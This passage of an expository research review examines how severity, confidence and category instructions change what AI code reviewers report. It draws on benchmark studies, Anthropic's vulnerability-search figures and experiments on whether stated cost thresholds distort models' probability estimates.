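This doesn't establish that the instruction failed. Abdo and Brom didn't test the reviewer without it, and the reviewer might have written even more in that case. They also had no answer key. If most of the documents did have defects, the reviewer was right to report them and the instruction's prediction was wrong. The instruction described a normal result but didn't ask the reviewer to leave anything out, and the rest of the setup supplied a list of defects to check and a severity level for minor remarks.

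Many of the reports also come from repeat reviews of the same document. Transcripts of the main sessions survive for three projects, though some are incomplete. In those projects, 51 calls were re-reviews, and 30 of those followed a report with no blocking finding. Six of the 30 produced a blocking finding. The document had changed between reviews, so these defects could be new or ones the reviewer had missed earlier.

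### Adding one instruction to a filter

The experiment that comes closest to changing a single instruction is from research on sorting warnings. For *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 200 warnings that two automatic detectors had raised about Android kernel drivers. Of these, 40 were confirmed bugs and 160 were false alarms. In one of the methods they tested, OpenAI's Codex decided which warnings to discard.

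Codex wrongly discarded 18 of the 40 bugs. When Li and colleagues told it to avoid false negatives (discarded bugs), it discarded 11 and removed 123 false alarms, compared with 124 before.

| | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs kept | 22 of 40 | 29 of 40 |
| False alarms kept | 36 of 160 | 37 of 160 |
| Recall | 55% | 73% |
| Precision | 38% | 44% |

Recall and precision both rose, which wouldn't normally happen if only the threshold for reporting had changed. The warnings were the same both times, so Codex could not have found more or fewer candidates. It may have checked each one more carefully, or required a better reason before discarding it.

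One of the bugs shows how a reviewer that reports only what looks certain could easily leave out a real problem. A driver checks that a number is no greater than 16 and then uses it as the limit of a loop that writes to a list. The check seems to make the code safe, and both an earlier model-based filter and a manual review had dismissed the warning. But the number is a 64-bit value that can be negative. A large negative value passes the check and can become positive when the program shortens it to 32 bits, so the loop writes past the end of the list.

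### Why the results differ

Whether a filter hides real problems depends on what it excludes. In VulnBench, the 20 vulnerabilities in the three classes were real by design, and Opus 5 found most of them with the audit prompt, so a rule that removed them could only lower recall. For Gemini 2.5 Pro in the attack logs, the events just below the bar included no attack that it hadn't already reported, so the strict bar didn't make it miss any. GPT-5's result on raw logs was closer to the VulnBench case. In Abdo and Brom's workflow, nobody knows what, if anything, the reviewer left out.

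The wording of the rule also seems to matter. No Claude Code configuration in VulnBench reported any ReDoS flaw in the three applications that had one, as expected from an outright ban. The demand for extremely high confidence had a less predictable effect. Opus 5 still reported all six cases of prototype pollution, but only six of the 11 open redirects. Perhaps it assigned the prototype pollution cases higher confidence or severity. The remark that clean reports were normal had no visible effect. Vaguer rules therefore seem to have less effect, but this comparison covers different kinds of work and includes very few cases for the concrete rules.

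Naming a class of vulnerability can also steer a model towards it. Neef and colleagues found that prompts naming the right class led to more detections overall than prompts asking for vulnerabilities in general, though some models, including Claude Opus 4.6, reported fewer findings with the narrower prompt. An instruction about categories can thus affect the search, even if it only affected the reporting of the open redirects that Snyk Code gave the agent.

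The choice of model can't explain the contrast between VulnBench and the audit-trail study. Opus 5 ran in the VulnBench control and also reviewed Abdo and Brom's projects wherever transcripts survive. It followed an explicit ban but returned very few clean reports when told to expect them. Among the attack investigators, however, the model made a large difference, as the results for GPT-5 and Gemini show.

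None of these experiments tests Anthropic's claim that its newer models follow filtering instructions more closely than older ones. A test would require running an old and a new model, each with and without the instruction. Tal and colleagues ran the control only for Opus 5. Claude Sonnet 5 matched 6 of the 20 restricted vulnerabilities with `/security-review`, but without a control, that result doesn't show how many it could have found.

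### No test of a severity line alone

Searches of preprints up to early December 2026 found no experiment that adds or removes only a severity instruction, such as "only report high-severity issues". This is the wording that people use most naturally and the first that Anthropic warns about. Its effect on recall therefore still has to be inferred from the effects of rules about category, confidence and proof.

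Several studies come close to testing the effect of reporting instructions. When Yang and colleagues added Codex Security to GPT-5.6 sol, empty reports rose from 41 to 72 out of 265, but the add-on changed the whole procedure. Neef and colleagues included the sentence "It's okay if you do not find any vulnerabilities" in their shorter prompts, but didn't test its effect separately.

*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) tested six reviewers on short functions. They raised fewer false alarms when the prompt asked only for a verdict than when it also asked for an explanation and a fix. Neither prompt set a reporting threshold, but the requested output still changed which programs the reviewers rejected, so a test of a severity threshold would have to keep the output format fixed. Single runs would also be unreliable, since the reviewers reversed 28 of their 167 rejections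 of correct programs when they judged the programs a second time.

The baseline without the severity instruction matters because reviewers tend to miss minor defects even without that instruction. In *CR-Bench* (2026), every agent had higher recall on high-severity defects than on medium- or low-severity ones, so a report with few minor defects does not prove that the model obeyed the instruction.

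VulnBench would be a reasonable place to start because its output format already requires a severity for each finding, from low to critical. Someone could run the audit prompt several times unchanged and several times with an added sentence asking for only high and critical findings. If the instruction only made the model withhold findings, the second set of reports should resemble the first without the low and medium findings. If findings rated high in the first set were also missing from the second, the instruction would have changed the model's search or judgement too.

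## Severity, confidence and category as grounds for leaving a finding out

Unlike a request for only high and critical findings, the instruction "only report important issues" does not name the scale to use. A reviewer could read it as a severity rule (leave out what does little harm), a confidence rule (leave out what may not be real) or a category rule (leave out whole kinds of problem, such as style). These rules remove different findings and lead to different mistakes.

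### Four candidates under three rules

Suppose a reviewer has noticed four things in a code change:

- A comment contains a misspelled word. There is no doubt about it.
- A backup routine may delete the old copy before it has finished writing the new one. The reviewer can't see whether other code prevents this.
- An import tool crashes on files of exactly 65,536 rows. The crash is certain, but almost nobody will have such a file.
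- A function might read better if it were split in two. Other programmers could well disagree.

| Candidate | Severity rule | Confidence rule | Category rule (no style or wording) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain typo | Leave out | Report | Leave out |
| Doubtful data-loss bug | Report | Leave out | Report |
| Certain but rare crash | Depends on whether rarity counts | Report | Report |
| Doubtful style point | Leave out | Leave out | Leave out |

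Severity, confidence and category give the same result only for the style point. Omitting the data-loss bug would be a serious mistake, since most teams would want to hear about it, but a reviewer that takes "important" to mean "well established" will leave it out.

A rare crash is hard to grade even under a plain severity rule, because severity scales often leave unclear whether rarity counts. The prompt that *CR-Bench* used to label its defects gives "system crash" as an example of critical severity and "edge cases" as an example of low severity, so a crash on an edge case fits both. The benchmark's prompts are also inconsistent with each other. One of its reviewers had instructions to rate data corruption as medium, while the labeling prompt puts data loss under critical. Two models could therefore grade the same bug differently even if they agree on what it does.

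That reviewer's first prompt also combined a category rule, to report actual bugs and not style, with a confidence rule, to report only issues the model was confident were real. A follow-up prompt then told the same model to keep an issue when in doubt.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a review step that combined severity and confidence in a single question. Anthropic's security researchers had the model search open-source programs for vulnerabilities, then gave each bug report to a final agent and asked it to confirm "if it's real and interesting". They added this step to remove bugs that are valid but affect one user in a million. A "no" from that agent doesn't show whether the report was a false alarm or a real bug that affects few users.

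Figures from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) show that the difference between confidence and severity matters in practice. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, checked 1,752 vulnerabilities that Claude Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real, but confirmed only 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. A perfect confidence rule would have removed the 165 false findings and kept the 493 that were real but less serious.

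Of the three kinds of rule, a category rule has the most predictable effects. Anyone who reads the exclusion list in Claude Code's security review can tell which classes of flaw will be missing or rare in its reports. But a flaw's category is a poor guide to how much harm it can do. A misspelled word in a comment and a misspelled name in a settings file are both typos, but the second could switch off a login check.

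### What a few wrong grades do to the report

A severity rule is meant to exclude minor findings. It can also exclude serious ones if the reviewer finds a bug and accepts that it is real, but underrates its severity.

In a hypothetical review, a model has 100 real candidate findings, 20 serious and 80 minor, and is told to report only serious issues. It grades 85% of the serious ones correctly and overrates 10% of the minor ones.

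| | Reported | Left out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 17 | 3 | 20 |
| Minor | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

Every finding in the report is real, so its precision is 100%, but about a third of the findings are not serious. Its recall is 25% overall and 85% on serious problems. A model that graded severity perfectly would report exactly the 20 serious findings and have an overall recall of 20%. Overall recall therefore rises when the model overrates minor problems, even though the instruction was to report only serious ones.

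The reader can see the eight overrated findings and complain about them. The three underrated ones are dropped silently, along with 72 findings that the model was right to leave out. Even if the harness kept a list of all 75, someone who checked ten at random would have only a 35% chance of finding a serious one.

Adding a confidence rule leaves more serious problems out of the report. If the instruction is to report only what is "near-certain and severe", and the model is near-certain about 14 of the 17 serious problems it would otherwise report, the report omits six of the 20 instead of three.

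The proportion of serious problems in this example is close to the proportion among problems that human reviewers raise. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) presents MCR-Bench, a set of 2,269 tasks built from real pull requests that went through several rounds of review. About 23% of its defects are "major" or worse, and 47% are "minor" or "trivial". The remaining 30% are "normal", meaning that part of a function fails under specific conditions. An instruction to report only serious defects could mean major and above, which leaves out 77% of these defects, or normal and above, which leaves out 47%.

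### How well models grade severity

The 85% in the example is invented. Studies of real grading find that models rate problems too high much more often than too low.

In an early test, *Prompting the Priorities*, Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues (2025) gave 384 known vulnerabilities to four models, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek R1, and tried twelve styles of prompt. The models answered four questions about each vulnerability, such as whether attackers were already exploiting it, and a fixed decision tree turned the answers into one of four levels of urgency. Agreement with the reference levels was very poor, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.06 and 0.10, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. All four models overrated urgency more often than they underrated it. Gemini Flash 1.5 got the most levels right but also underrated urgency the most often. These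 models are old and mostly small, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest.

*Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) found the same tendency in a larger group of models. The models used CVSS, a standard severity scale from 0 to 10, to score the flaws in 240 bug bounty reports, which outside researchers submit to companies in the hope of being paid. The best combination of model and prompt put 49.6% of the reports at the right severity level, compared with 39% for always answering "medium". Every combination scored at least 45% of the reports too high. When the prompt included a worked example, no model rated more than one of the 25 low-severity reports as low.

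Feng and colleagues attribute this to what each score requires. One plausible attack is enough to justify a high score, but "a low score is a claim of absence", because the grader has to rule out every worse outcome. The models they examined in detail treated phrases such as "could lead to" as if the damage had happened, and assumed the worst when a report left something out.

A model that overrates severity can still leave out serious findings under a severity rule, depending on where the threshold is. In the same test, 43 reports were critical, but Qwen2.5-7B rated only two reports critical. If it had followed the instruction "only report critical issues", it would have left out at least 41 of the 43. Only rating errors that cross the threshold affect the report, so overall accuracy is a poor guide to how many serious findings a rule will leave out.

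Most of the models in that study are also well behind current ones, and they graded other people's reports, not bugs they had found themselves. The best evidence on a recent model grading its own findings comes from Anthropic's vulnerability search, and it is mixed. In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues wrote that expert contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating for 89% of 198 reports, and to within one level for 98%. The Glasswing figures from May look worse. Only 69% of the real vulnerabilities that the model had rated high or critical kept a rating in that range, so exact agreement on them was at most 69%.

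Agreement was even lower for published findings. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* compares the model's ratings for 27 published vulnerabilities with those of independent scorers and the software's maintainers.

| Severity | Claude Mythos Preview | Independent scorers and maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 1 |
| High | 15 | 16 |
| Medium | 4 | 8 |
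| Low | 0 | 2 |

The model had overrated 13 of the 27 and underrated one. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found a similar gap a few months later in Anthropic's public ledger. Among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers might have reasons to play down flaws in their own software, but some of their corrections rest on facts the model didn't have. Claude rated a flaw in Temporal Server, a program that runs long business processes, as critical because an attacker could interfere with other users' work. The maintainers gave it a low score of 2.3 because the attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. A model that reviews a code change often lacks the same kind of information, since the code rarely shows who can reach it once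 it is running.

None of these figures measures how often the model underrates a serious flaw, which is the error that causes a severity rule to leave one out. Anthropic sends the vulnerabilities it believes to be most severe to human reviewers first, so a serious flaw that Claude has rated low is unlikely to reach anyone who could correct the rating. By May, the model had rated 6,202 of its 23,019 candidates high or critical and the other 16,817 medium or low. Nobody has published the percentage of the second group that is in fact serious, but if it were 2%, that would be about 336 flaws.

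Anthropic's (2026) disclosure dashboard keeps the ratings from Claude, the outside firm and the maintainer separate. By November 2, the firms had reviewed 6,376 of 37,966 candidates. If they also graded a random sample of the findings that Claude had rated low, they could estimate what a severity rule loses.

A finding can be rated too low because its evidence is in the wrong place. *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) gives the example of a flaw that leaks administrators' passwords but is rated "low" because the proof is in the written description instead of the form field meant for it. This example is an illustration, not a measured case.

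Human graders disagree too, so some "wrong" grades are a matter of opinion. Feng and colleagues examined four reports closely and found that the two published severity scores differed for three. For a website that let users change their email address without entering a password, the scores were 8.1 and 3.5. An instruction to report only high-severity issues would include that finding under the first score and exclude it under the second. Severity-weighted measures of recall, such as the one Kumar and colleagues use, also depend on these grades.

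### Minor defects that are already missing

Reviewers already miss some of the low-severity defects that a severity rule is meant to filter out. All four reviewers in the March 2026 version of *CR-Bench* had their lowest recall on low-severity defects, but only around a dozen of its 174 defects were low-severity, so this result is weak evidence on its own.

In the November version of the benchmark, Pereira and colleagues rely on the comparison between high and medium severity, where there are more defects. They also find the pattern in fewer models. When the reviewers could criticize and revise their own drafts, GPT-5.2 detected 45.8% of the high-severity defects and 27.0% of the medium-severity ones, and GPT-5 mini detected 48.8% and 26.0%. Two smaller open models, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS 20B, showed no clear difference between the two severity levels. Claude Opus 4.5 assigned the severity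 labels, so any errors in its grading affect these results.

The pattern has some support outside code. *What Makes a Good AI Review?* (2026), which compares AI reviews of research papers with human ones, found that the AI systems had higher recall on the concerns that decided whether a paper was accepted than on concerns overall.

A severity rule will therefore lower measured recall by less than the share of minor defects suggests. Suppose a program has 20 high-severity defects and 80 medium ones, and a reviewer detects them at the rates of GPT-5 mini. It finds about 10 of the high-severity defects and 21 of the medium ones, for a recall of 31%. If it applies a "high severity only" rule perfectly, recall falls to 10%, a loss of 21 points, although the rule excludes 80% of the defects.

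Filtering may also explain some of the gap between serious and minor defects. If minor defects are harder to be sure about, for example because nothing visibly breaks, the confidence rule in one of the March benchmark's prompts would have removed more of them.

### Naming the consequences that qualify

Anthropic advises teams that want a model to filter its own findings in a single pass to give it a concrete threshold rather than words like "important". In its example, the model should report any bug that could lead to incorrect behavior, a failed test or a misleading result, and may omit only nits such as pure style or naming preferences.

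Under this wording, the model should report the data-loss bug, because the bug only has to be possible. It should also report the crash, because the wording doesn't exclude rare events. It can leave out the typo in the comment and the style point.

It leaves open cases such as a missing test, slow code or a badly organized module, which don't clearly cause any of the three consequences but aren't purely matters of style either. Performance problems, changes to how code is organized or designed, and requests for tests make up about 34% of the defects in MCR-Bench. A team has to say whether it wants these reported.

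The same approach works for each of the three rules. These rewordings are illustrations, and nobody has tested them:

| Vague instruction | Rule it might mean | Concrete version |
|---|---|---|
| "Only serious issues" | Severity | Report anything that can crash the program, lose data or let in an unauthorized user, however rarely. |
| "Be conservative" | Confidence | Report a bug only if you can describe an input that triggers it. |
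| "Don't nitpick" | Category | Leave out formatting, naming and spelling in comments. |

The case for concrete wording rests mostly on this kind of reasoning. Anthropic gives no figures for its example and tells teams to try prompts on their own test cases. The example also sets a much lower threshold than "only report high-severity issues" does. The model should now report the `parseExpiry` fault from the login example, because making somebody log in an extra time counts as incorrect behavior. If recall rose after a team adopted this wording, the lower threshold could account for the whole increase. A fair test would compare a vague and a concrete instruction meant to allow the same findings, but the research on review or severity grading described here includes no such test.

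Research on grading offers only indirect, conflicting evidence. Al Haddad and colleagues found that prompts with worked examples did best. The two strongest styles reached F1 scores of 0.79 and 0.75 when judging whether attackers were exploiting a flaw, while one style without examples reached at most 0.64. These are each style's best results across several models and questions, so they overstate typical performance for all the styles. In the bug bounty study, a worked example lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by about four points and raised Llama 3.1 405B's by about the same amount. Small models gained more, but mainly because they stopped refusing or answering a different question.

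Feng and colleagues also tried making the input more concrete by rewriting four reports in a fixed format that separates what the reporter demonstrated from what the reporter only claimed. Claude Opus 5.5 scored both versions. From the original report on the email flaw, the model inferred a full account takeover that the reporter never mentioned, and scored the flaw 6.1. With the structured version, it gave 4.2. For another flaw, which lets an attacker run code, the score fell from 9.8 (critical) to 7.8 (high). The two published scores for that flaw are 9.4 and 9.8, both critical. Under the instruction "only report critical issues", the model would have left the flaw out when given the structured report.

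## Whether stating the threshold changes the model's judgement

Stating a confidence threshold in a prompt could change the model's estimate of how likely an issue is to be real, as well as whether it reports the issue. For example, the prompt for Claude Code's `/security-review` tells the model to flag only issues where it is more than 80% confident that an attacker could exploit them. A percentage looks more precise than a word like "important", but using one this way assumes that the model first estimates how likely an issue is to be real and then compares that estimate with 80%.

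### The threshold that follows from the costs

In decision theory, the probability that something is true depends on the evidence. How bad each possible mistake would be determines how to act on that probability, but should not change it.

Take a reviewer that has to accept or reject a patch, which is a proposed change to a program. Let p be the probability that the patch fails, C_FA the cost of accepting a patch that fails, and C_FR the cost of rejecting a patch that works. Accepting has an expected cost of p × C_FA, and rejecting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FR. The reviewer should reject when accepting would cost at least as much:

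p × C_FA ≥ (1 − p) × C_FR

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p ≥ C_FR / (C_FA + C_FR)

If both mistakes are equally bad, the reviewer should reject a patch when its chance of failing is above 1/2. If accepting a bad patch is ten times as bad as rejecting a good one, the threshold falls to 1/11, or about 9%. Suppose a patch has a 20% chance of failing. When the mistakes are equally bad, accepting it has an expected loss of 0.2 and rejecting it 0.8, so the reviewer should accept. At 10 to 1, accepting has an expected loss of 2.0 and rejecting still 0.8, so the reviewer should reject, even though the chance of failure hasn't changed.

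The same reasoning works for a single finding. If p is now the probability that a candidate is real, the reviewer should report it when p is at least the harm of a false alarm divided by the combined harm of a false alarm and a miss. A threshold of 80% is therefore right only if a false alarm does four times as much harm as a missed problem. That may be true of a suggestion about naming, but it is hardly true of a bug that deletes customers' data. One confidence threshold therefore can't suit candidates of very different severity.

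### One patch, two sets of costs

In *When Policies Change Probabilities*, Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) tested whether reviewers judge the probability separately from the costs. They took 360 issues from Python projects and chose two AI-written patches for each, one that had passed the benchmark's tests and one that had failed. Four systems reviewed these 720 patches: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Grok-4.3, Mistral-medium-3.5 and GPT-5.5 running in Codex. In the main comparison, each reviewer saw the issue, the patch, the code around the edits and a second model's card, marked WARNING or CLEAR. The reviewers had no tools, so they could not run the code.

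The prompt gave the two costs and the threshold that follows from them, and asked for both the probability of failure and a decision to accept or reject. Kudum and colleagues then sent the prompt again with only two lines changed. The cost of accepting a failing patch went from 1 to 10, and the stated threshold went from 0.5 to about 0.091.

As a check, they also changed the patch failure rate stated in the prompt, which should affect the estimate. When the stated rate was 10% instead of 50%, all four reviewers gave lower estimates, by 9 to 24 percentage points on average.

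The estimates moved by 13.6 to 16.9 points on average, although the costs should not have affected them. DeepSeek gave the same number under both prompts in 31% of pairs, and the other three models did so in about 10%.

Much of this change is ordinary variation, because the reviewers also gave different numbers when given the same prompt twice. Kudum and colleagues measured that variation on 40 cases per reviewer.

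| Reviewer | Movement in the main test (400 pairs) | Movement with changed costs (40 cases) | Movement with the same prompt (40 cases) | Average change, up or down (160 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 14.8 | 17.4 | 15.4 | −6.8 |
| Grok | 13.6 | 9.0 | 5.2 | +0.1 |
| Mistral | 16.9 | 11.4 | 4.6 | −7.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 15.3 | 15.4 | 10.5 | −9.6 |

In the 40 cases, the new costs added 3.8 percentage points of movement to Grok's estimates, 4.9 to GPT-5.5's and 6.8 to Mistral's, all statistically clear differences. The 2.0 points added to DeepSeek's could be chance. The effect of the costs is therefore a good deal smaller than the headline figures suggest. But DeepSeek probably responded to the costs too, because its estimates fell by 6.8 points on average in the larger set of cases, and random variation should have raised estimates about as often as it lowered them.

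When warned that mistakes have serious consequences, three of the four models gave patches, good and bad together, a lower chance of failing. This is odd, because such a warning might be expected to make a reviewer more pessimistic. Grok's average stayed the same, though its individual estimates moved in both directions.

When the card read CLEAR, Mistral gave the printed threshold as its estimate in 37 of 80 cases, but it never gave that number in the 80 matching cases where the prompt didn't print it. When the prompt raised the cost to 20 and printed the new threshold of about 0.048, Mistral gave that number in 18 of 40 cases. It may have copied the threshold, shifted its estimate towards it, or chosen to reject first and then picked a number that justified rejection. The experiment can't show which of these happened. Grok and GPT-5.5 never repeated a printed threshold in these tests, so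 copying doesn't explain their results.

The estimates also became less accurate. Kudum and colleagues used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability of failure and the outcome (1 for a failure, 0 for a pass), so lower is better. The score rose by 0.032 on average. Half the patches failed, and a reviewer that always answered 50% would score 0.25. With the 10-to-1 costs in the prompt, all four reviewers scored worse than that, from 0.268 to 0.308.

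### Applying the rule in code

A reviewer could also lose money by ignoring its own estimate. To separate the two problems, Kudum and colleagues had a program apply the 10-to-1 threshold to the reviewers' probabilities, once using those given under the 10-to-1 prompt and once using those given under equal costs. The table shows the average loss per issue, where accepting the failing patch costs 10 and rejecting the working one costs 1. Rejecting every patch would give an average loss of exactly 1.

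| Reviewer | Reviewer's own decision | Code, with 10-to-1 estimates | Code, with equal-cost estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 2.550 | 2.400 | 1.130 |
| Grok | 1.365 | 1.235 | 1.000 |
| Mistral | 2.480 | 2.440 | 1.010 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.740 | 3.530 | 1.080 |

The first two columns are close, so most of the loss came from the reviewers' estimates, not from misapplying the threshold. Grok and GPT-5.5 made the decision implied by their own estimates at least 96% of the time. For every reviewer, applying the same rule to the estimates it gave for the same patches under equal costs led to a lower loss.

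The equal-cost numbers are still not good enough to use. None of them did better than rejecting every patch, and the program accepted at most 2.25% of patches when using them. The losses and acceptance rates imply that it accepted 22 patches across the four reviewers and that 6 of those, or 27%, failed. At 10 to 1, accepting patches reduces the loss only if fewer than 1 in 11 of them fail. The failure rate was well above that, so the lower losses come mainly from accepting almost nothing.

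Kudum and colleagues also built a pipeline that fully separates estimating risk from applying the threshold. The reviewer estimates the risk without seeing the penalties for errors. A program then adjusts the estimate using earlier results, combines it with a score from the second model, and applies the threshold. With equal penalties, this pipeline accepted 58% to 68% of patches and lost 0.69 to 0.85 per issue. At 10 to 1 it accepted none, whichever reviewer supplied the estimates. Keeping the penalties out of the prompt avoided the large losses, but the reviewers still couldn't tell good patches from bad ones well enough for the pipeline to accept any at 10 to 1.

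Kudum and colleagues compared a reviewer that revised its own estimate with a program that made the adjustment by formula, using prompts that stated how reliable the warning card was. The program's estimates were also more accurate in this case, in 11 of 12 comparisons.

### "Only report if you are 80% sure"

The experiment gives reason to doubt the percentages a model produces under such an instruction. The model might call a bug 85% certain because that is enough to report it, or it might give a lower figure than it would have without the instruction. If a team saved these percentages to compare models or choose a better threshold later, the old threshold would already have influenced them.

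The effect of an 80% threshold on a list of findings is harder to predict. The reviewers in this experiment had to accept or reject a whole patch and couldn't leave anything out. The thresholds were 50% or lower. The costs and the threshold always changed together, so either one could have changed the estimates, and an instruction to be 80% sure usually doesn't mention costs. The estimates also moved in different directions for different reviewers, so this result can't be used to predict whether a given model would report too much or too little.

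Experiments with factual questions come closer to the wording of instructions that set a reporting threshold. The model may decline to answer, much as a reviewer may leave out a finding. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, told twelve versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, to answer only if their probability of being right was above a stated level. At a threshold of 75%, they declined 20% of the questions. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with an answer or with "I abstain", they declined 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased the share of declined questions, but the share fell by less than one percentage point.

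If models reviewing code behaved this way, the instruction "only report if you are 80% sure" would mainly let them withhold findings, and changing 80 to 60 would have little effect. This is a large extrapolation from small models answering trivia. Still, a team could easily mistake a shorter report for proof that its model was applying the threshold.

Larger models adjust to a stated confidence threshold, but not precisely. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, by Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), GPT-4o and three other models could pass a multiple-choice question to an adviser if their confidence was below a stated level. They passed more questions to the adviser as the level rose. But according to Moon, GPT-4o withheld answers to 47% of the questions even when it needed to be only 10% confident.

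The prompt's wording also mattered. The prompt that worked for GPT-4o had almost no effect on Gemma 3 27B, which skipped fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt. With 13 of them, Gemma skipped more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%, where a model that followed the instruction would skip nearly every question.

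Unlike some other studies, *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that models' average stated confidence stayed about the same as the stakes rose. Ten models received one point for a right answer, nothing for declining, and a penalty for a wrong answer that ranged from 0.1 to 100 points. To maximize its expected score when the penalty is 10, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% sure. But the models kept answering almost every question as the penalty rose, and they lost many points on hard ones.

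This conflicts with the patch experiment less than it seems to, because an average can stay flat while individual estimates move, as Grok's did. The two studies also agree that applying the threshold afterwards helps, but only to a limited extent. When Wang and colleagues applied it to the models' stated confidence, all ten models scored higher on the hardest question set at penalties of 10 or more, but they still scored below zero, the score for declining every question.

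The best evidence that newer models do better comes from *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, by Smolin and Wilder (2026). They asked nine models about kidney disease screening, a social deduction game and the results of social science experiments. For each case they collected probability estimates and decisions under different prompts, then worked out how likely an event had to be before the model acted on it. Some prompts stated the threshold directly, some gave the penalty for each mistake, and some described a bet with equivalent odds.

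Smolin and Wilder show the thresholds at which three models acted. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three, came closest to the thresholds in its instructions, and the way the prompt expressed them made little difference. The weaker models strayed further and often needed a higher probability to act when the prompt described a bet. Part of the evidence came from questions that mentioned no threshold, so if stating the threshold had changed GPT-5.6 Terra's judgement much, its decisions should have strayed from the instructed level.

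Accurate risk estimates don't guarantee good decisions once the prompt states the costs. Of the four patch reviewers, GPT-5.5 gave the most accurate estimates when the prompt mentioned no costs but had the highest loss when the prompt included them. A team can compare its own model's estimates with and without the threshold line, or ask only for the probability and apply the threshold in code, as a two-stage review does. Kudum and colleagues suggest that a single prompt might also work if the model has to commit to an estimate before it sees the costs, but they didn't test this.

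### Asking for an explanation and a fix

A prompt can change a model's verdict without mentioning a threshold. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked five models whether short Python programs met a written requirement. Each task had a correct version and a buggy one. One prompt required only a yes or no, a second also required an explanation, and a third required both, plus a corrected program if the answer was no.

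GPT-4o changed the most. On the HumanEval set of programs, it wrongly rejected 26% of correct programs when it gave only a verdict, 59% when it also had to explain, and 73% when it had to explain and fix. On another set, MBPP, the figure rose from 36% to 88%. GPT-4o also stopped accepting the few buggy programs it had accepted before. Jin and Chen conclude that longer prompts make models more likely to reject programs.

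The prompts ask for the verdict first, and GPT-4o doesn't reason at length before it answers, so it would normally have given its yes or no before writing any explanation. Asking for an explanation and a fix therefore seems to have been enough to change the verdict.

Mistral Small was an exception. It rejected fewer correct programs when it had to explain its answer, and rejected more only when it also had to supply a fix. In 48% of the wrong rejections that came with a reason, the model claimed that the program's logic was faulty, often without giving an example of an input that would fail. In another 14%, it invented a requirement. An instruction to skip nitpicks would have removed few of these false alarms, because the models presented them as real bugs rather than matters of style.

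*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* repeated the experiment in November 2026 with the same three prompts and six newer models, and added Java programs. The models wrongly rejected 10.6% of correct programs when asked only for a verdict, 14.0% when also asked for an explanation, and 16.0% when asked for an explanation and a fix. In 2,537 comparisons of the same model on the same correct program, 158 verdicts changed from acceptance to rejection when the prompt also requested an explanation and a fix, and 22 changed from rejection to acceptance, a net increase in wrong rejections of 5.4 percentage points.

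The increase in the original study was much larger, averaging 18.8 points, but that study used different models and a different answer key. Its code never ran the MBPP tests, so it marked every MBPP program that loaded as correct. The replication corrected this and other labels, but 79 programs still marked as correct turned out to have real defects. With those programs excluded and a few other labels corrected, wrong rejections rose by 2.2 points, from 3.7% to 5.9%. Some of the additional rejections were therefore right, which suggests that the longer request led the reviewers to find more real faults as well as raise more false alarms.

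The request affected stronger models less. It added 7.8 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 but 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5, and 8.3 for Qwen 3.8 Flash but 2.1 for Qwen 3.7 Plus.

By contrast, agents in Momeu and Sen's Rust audits tended to report fewer findings when asked for evidence with each one. Perhaps having to give evidence makes an agent hold back, while a request for a fix suggests that there is something to fix. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* mentions models' tendency to agree with the premise of a request as one possible reason that they edit correct code.

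For a person reading the review, the longer answer can be worth the additional false alarms. The reviewers accepted few buggy programs under either prompt, 1.0% with a verdict alone and 0.8% with the full request. But when they correctly rejected a program under the full request, their proposed fix passed the tests 93% of the time. By the replication's estimate, for 100 submissions of which 10 are buggy, the full request would produce about two more wrong rejections and nine working fixes. An automatic gate that uses only the yes or no would make the additional wrong rejections without using the fixes.

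## Reporting everything first and filtering afterwards

A two-stage review leaves the filtering instruction out of the search. The first step lists every possible problem with a confidence and a severity, and the second decides which ones the reader sees. The second step can still remove real problems, but it can't shorten the search because it runs afterwards, and it can keep a list of what it removed. Anthropic recommends this for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and writes that moving the confidence filter out of the search "often helps", but gives no figures.

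### What the coverage prompt asks for

Anthropic's suggested prompt for Opus 4.8 has four sentences. In paraphrase:

1. Report every issue, including uncertain and minor ones. This removes the confidence threshold and the severity threshold together.
2. Don't filter for importance or confidence, because a separate verification step will do that. The model no longer has to keep the report short for the reader's sake.
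3. Aim for "coverage". This tells the model which mistake is worse: to "silently drop a real bug", rather than to report something that a later step removes.
4. Give a confidence level and an estimated severity for each finding. The later step needs these to rank the findings.

The prompt doesn't exclude any category of issue, so "every issue" includes naming and formatting. A team that never wants comments on these can still exclude them during the search, because the effects of excluding a category are fairly easy to predict.

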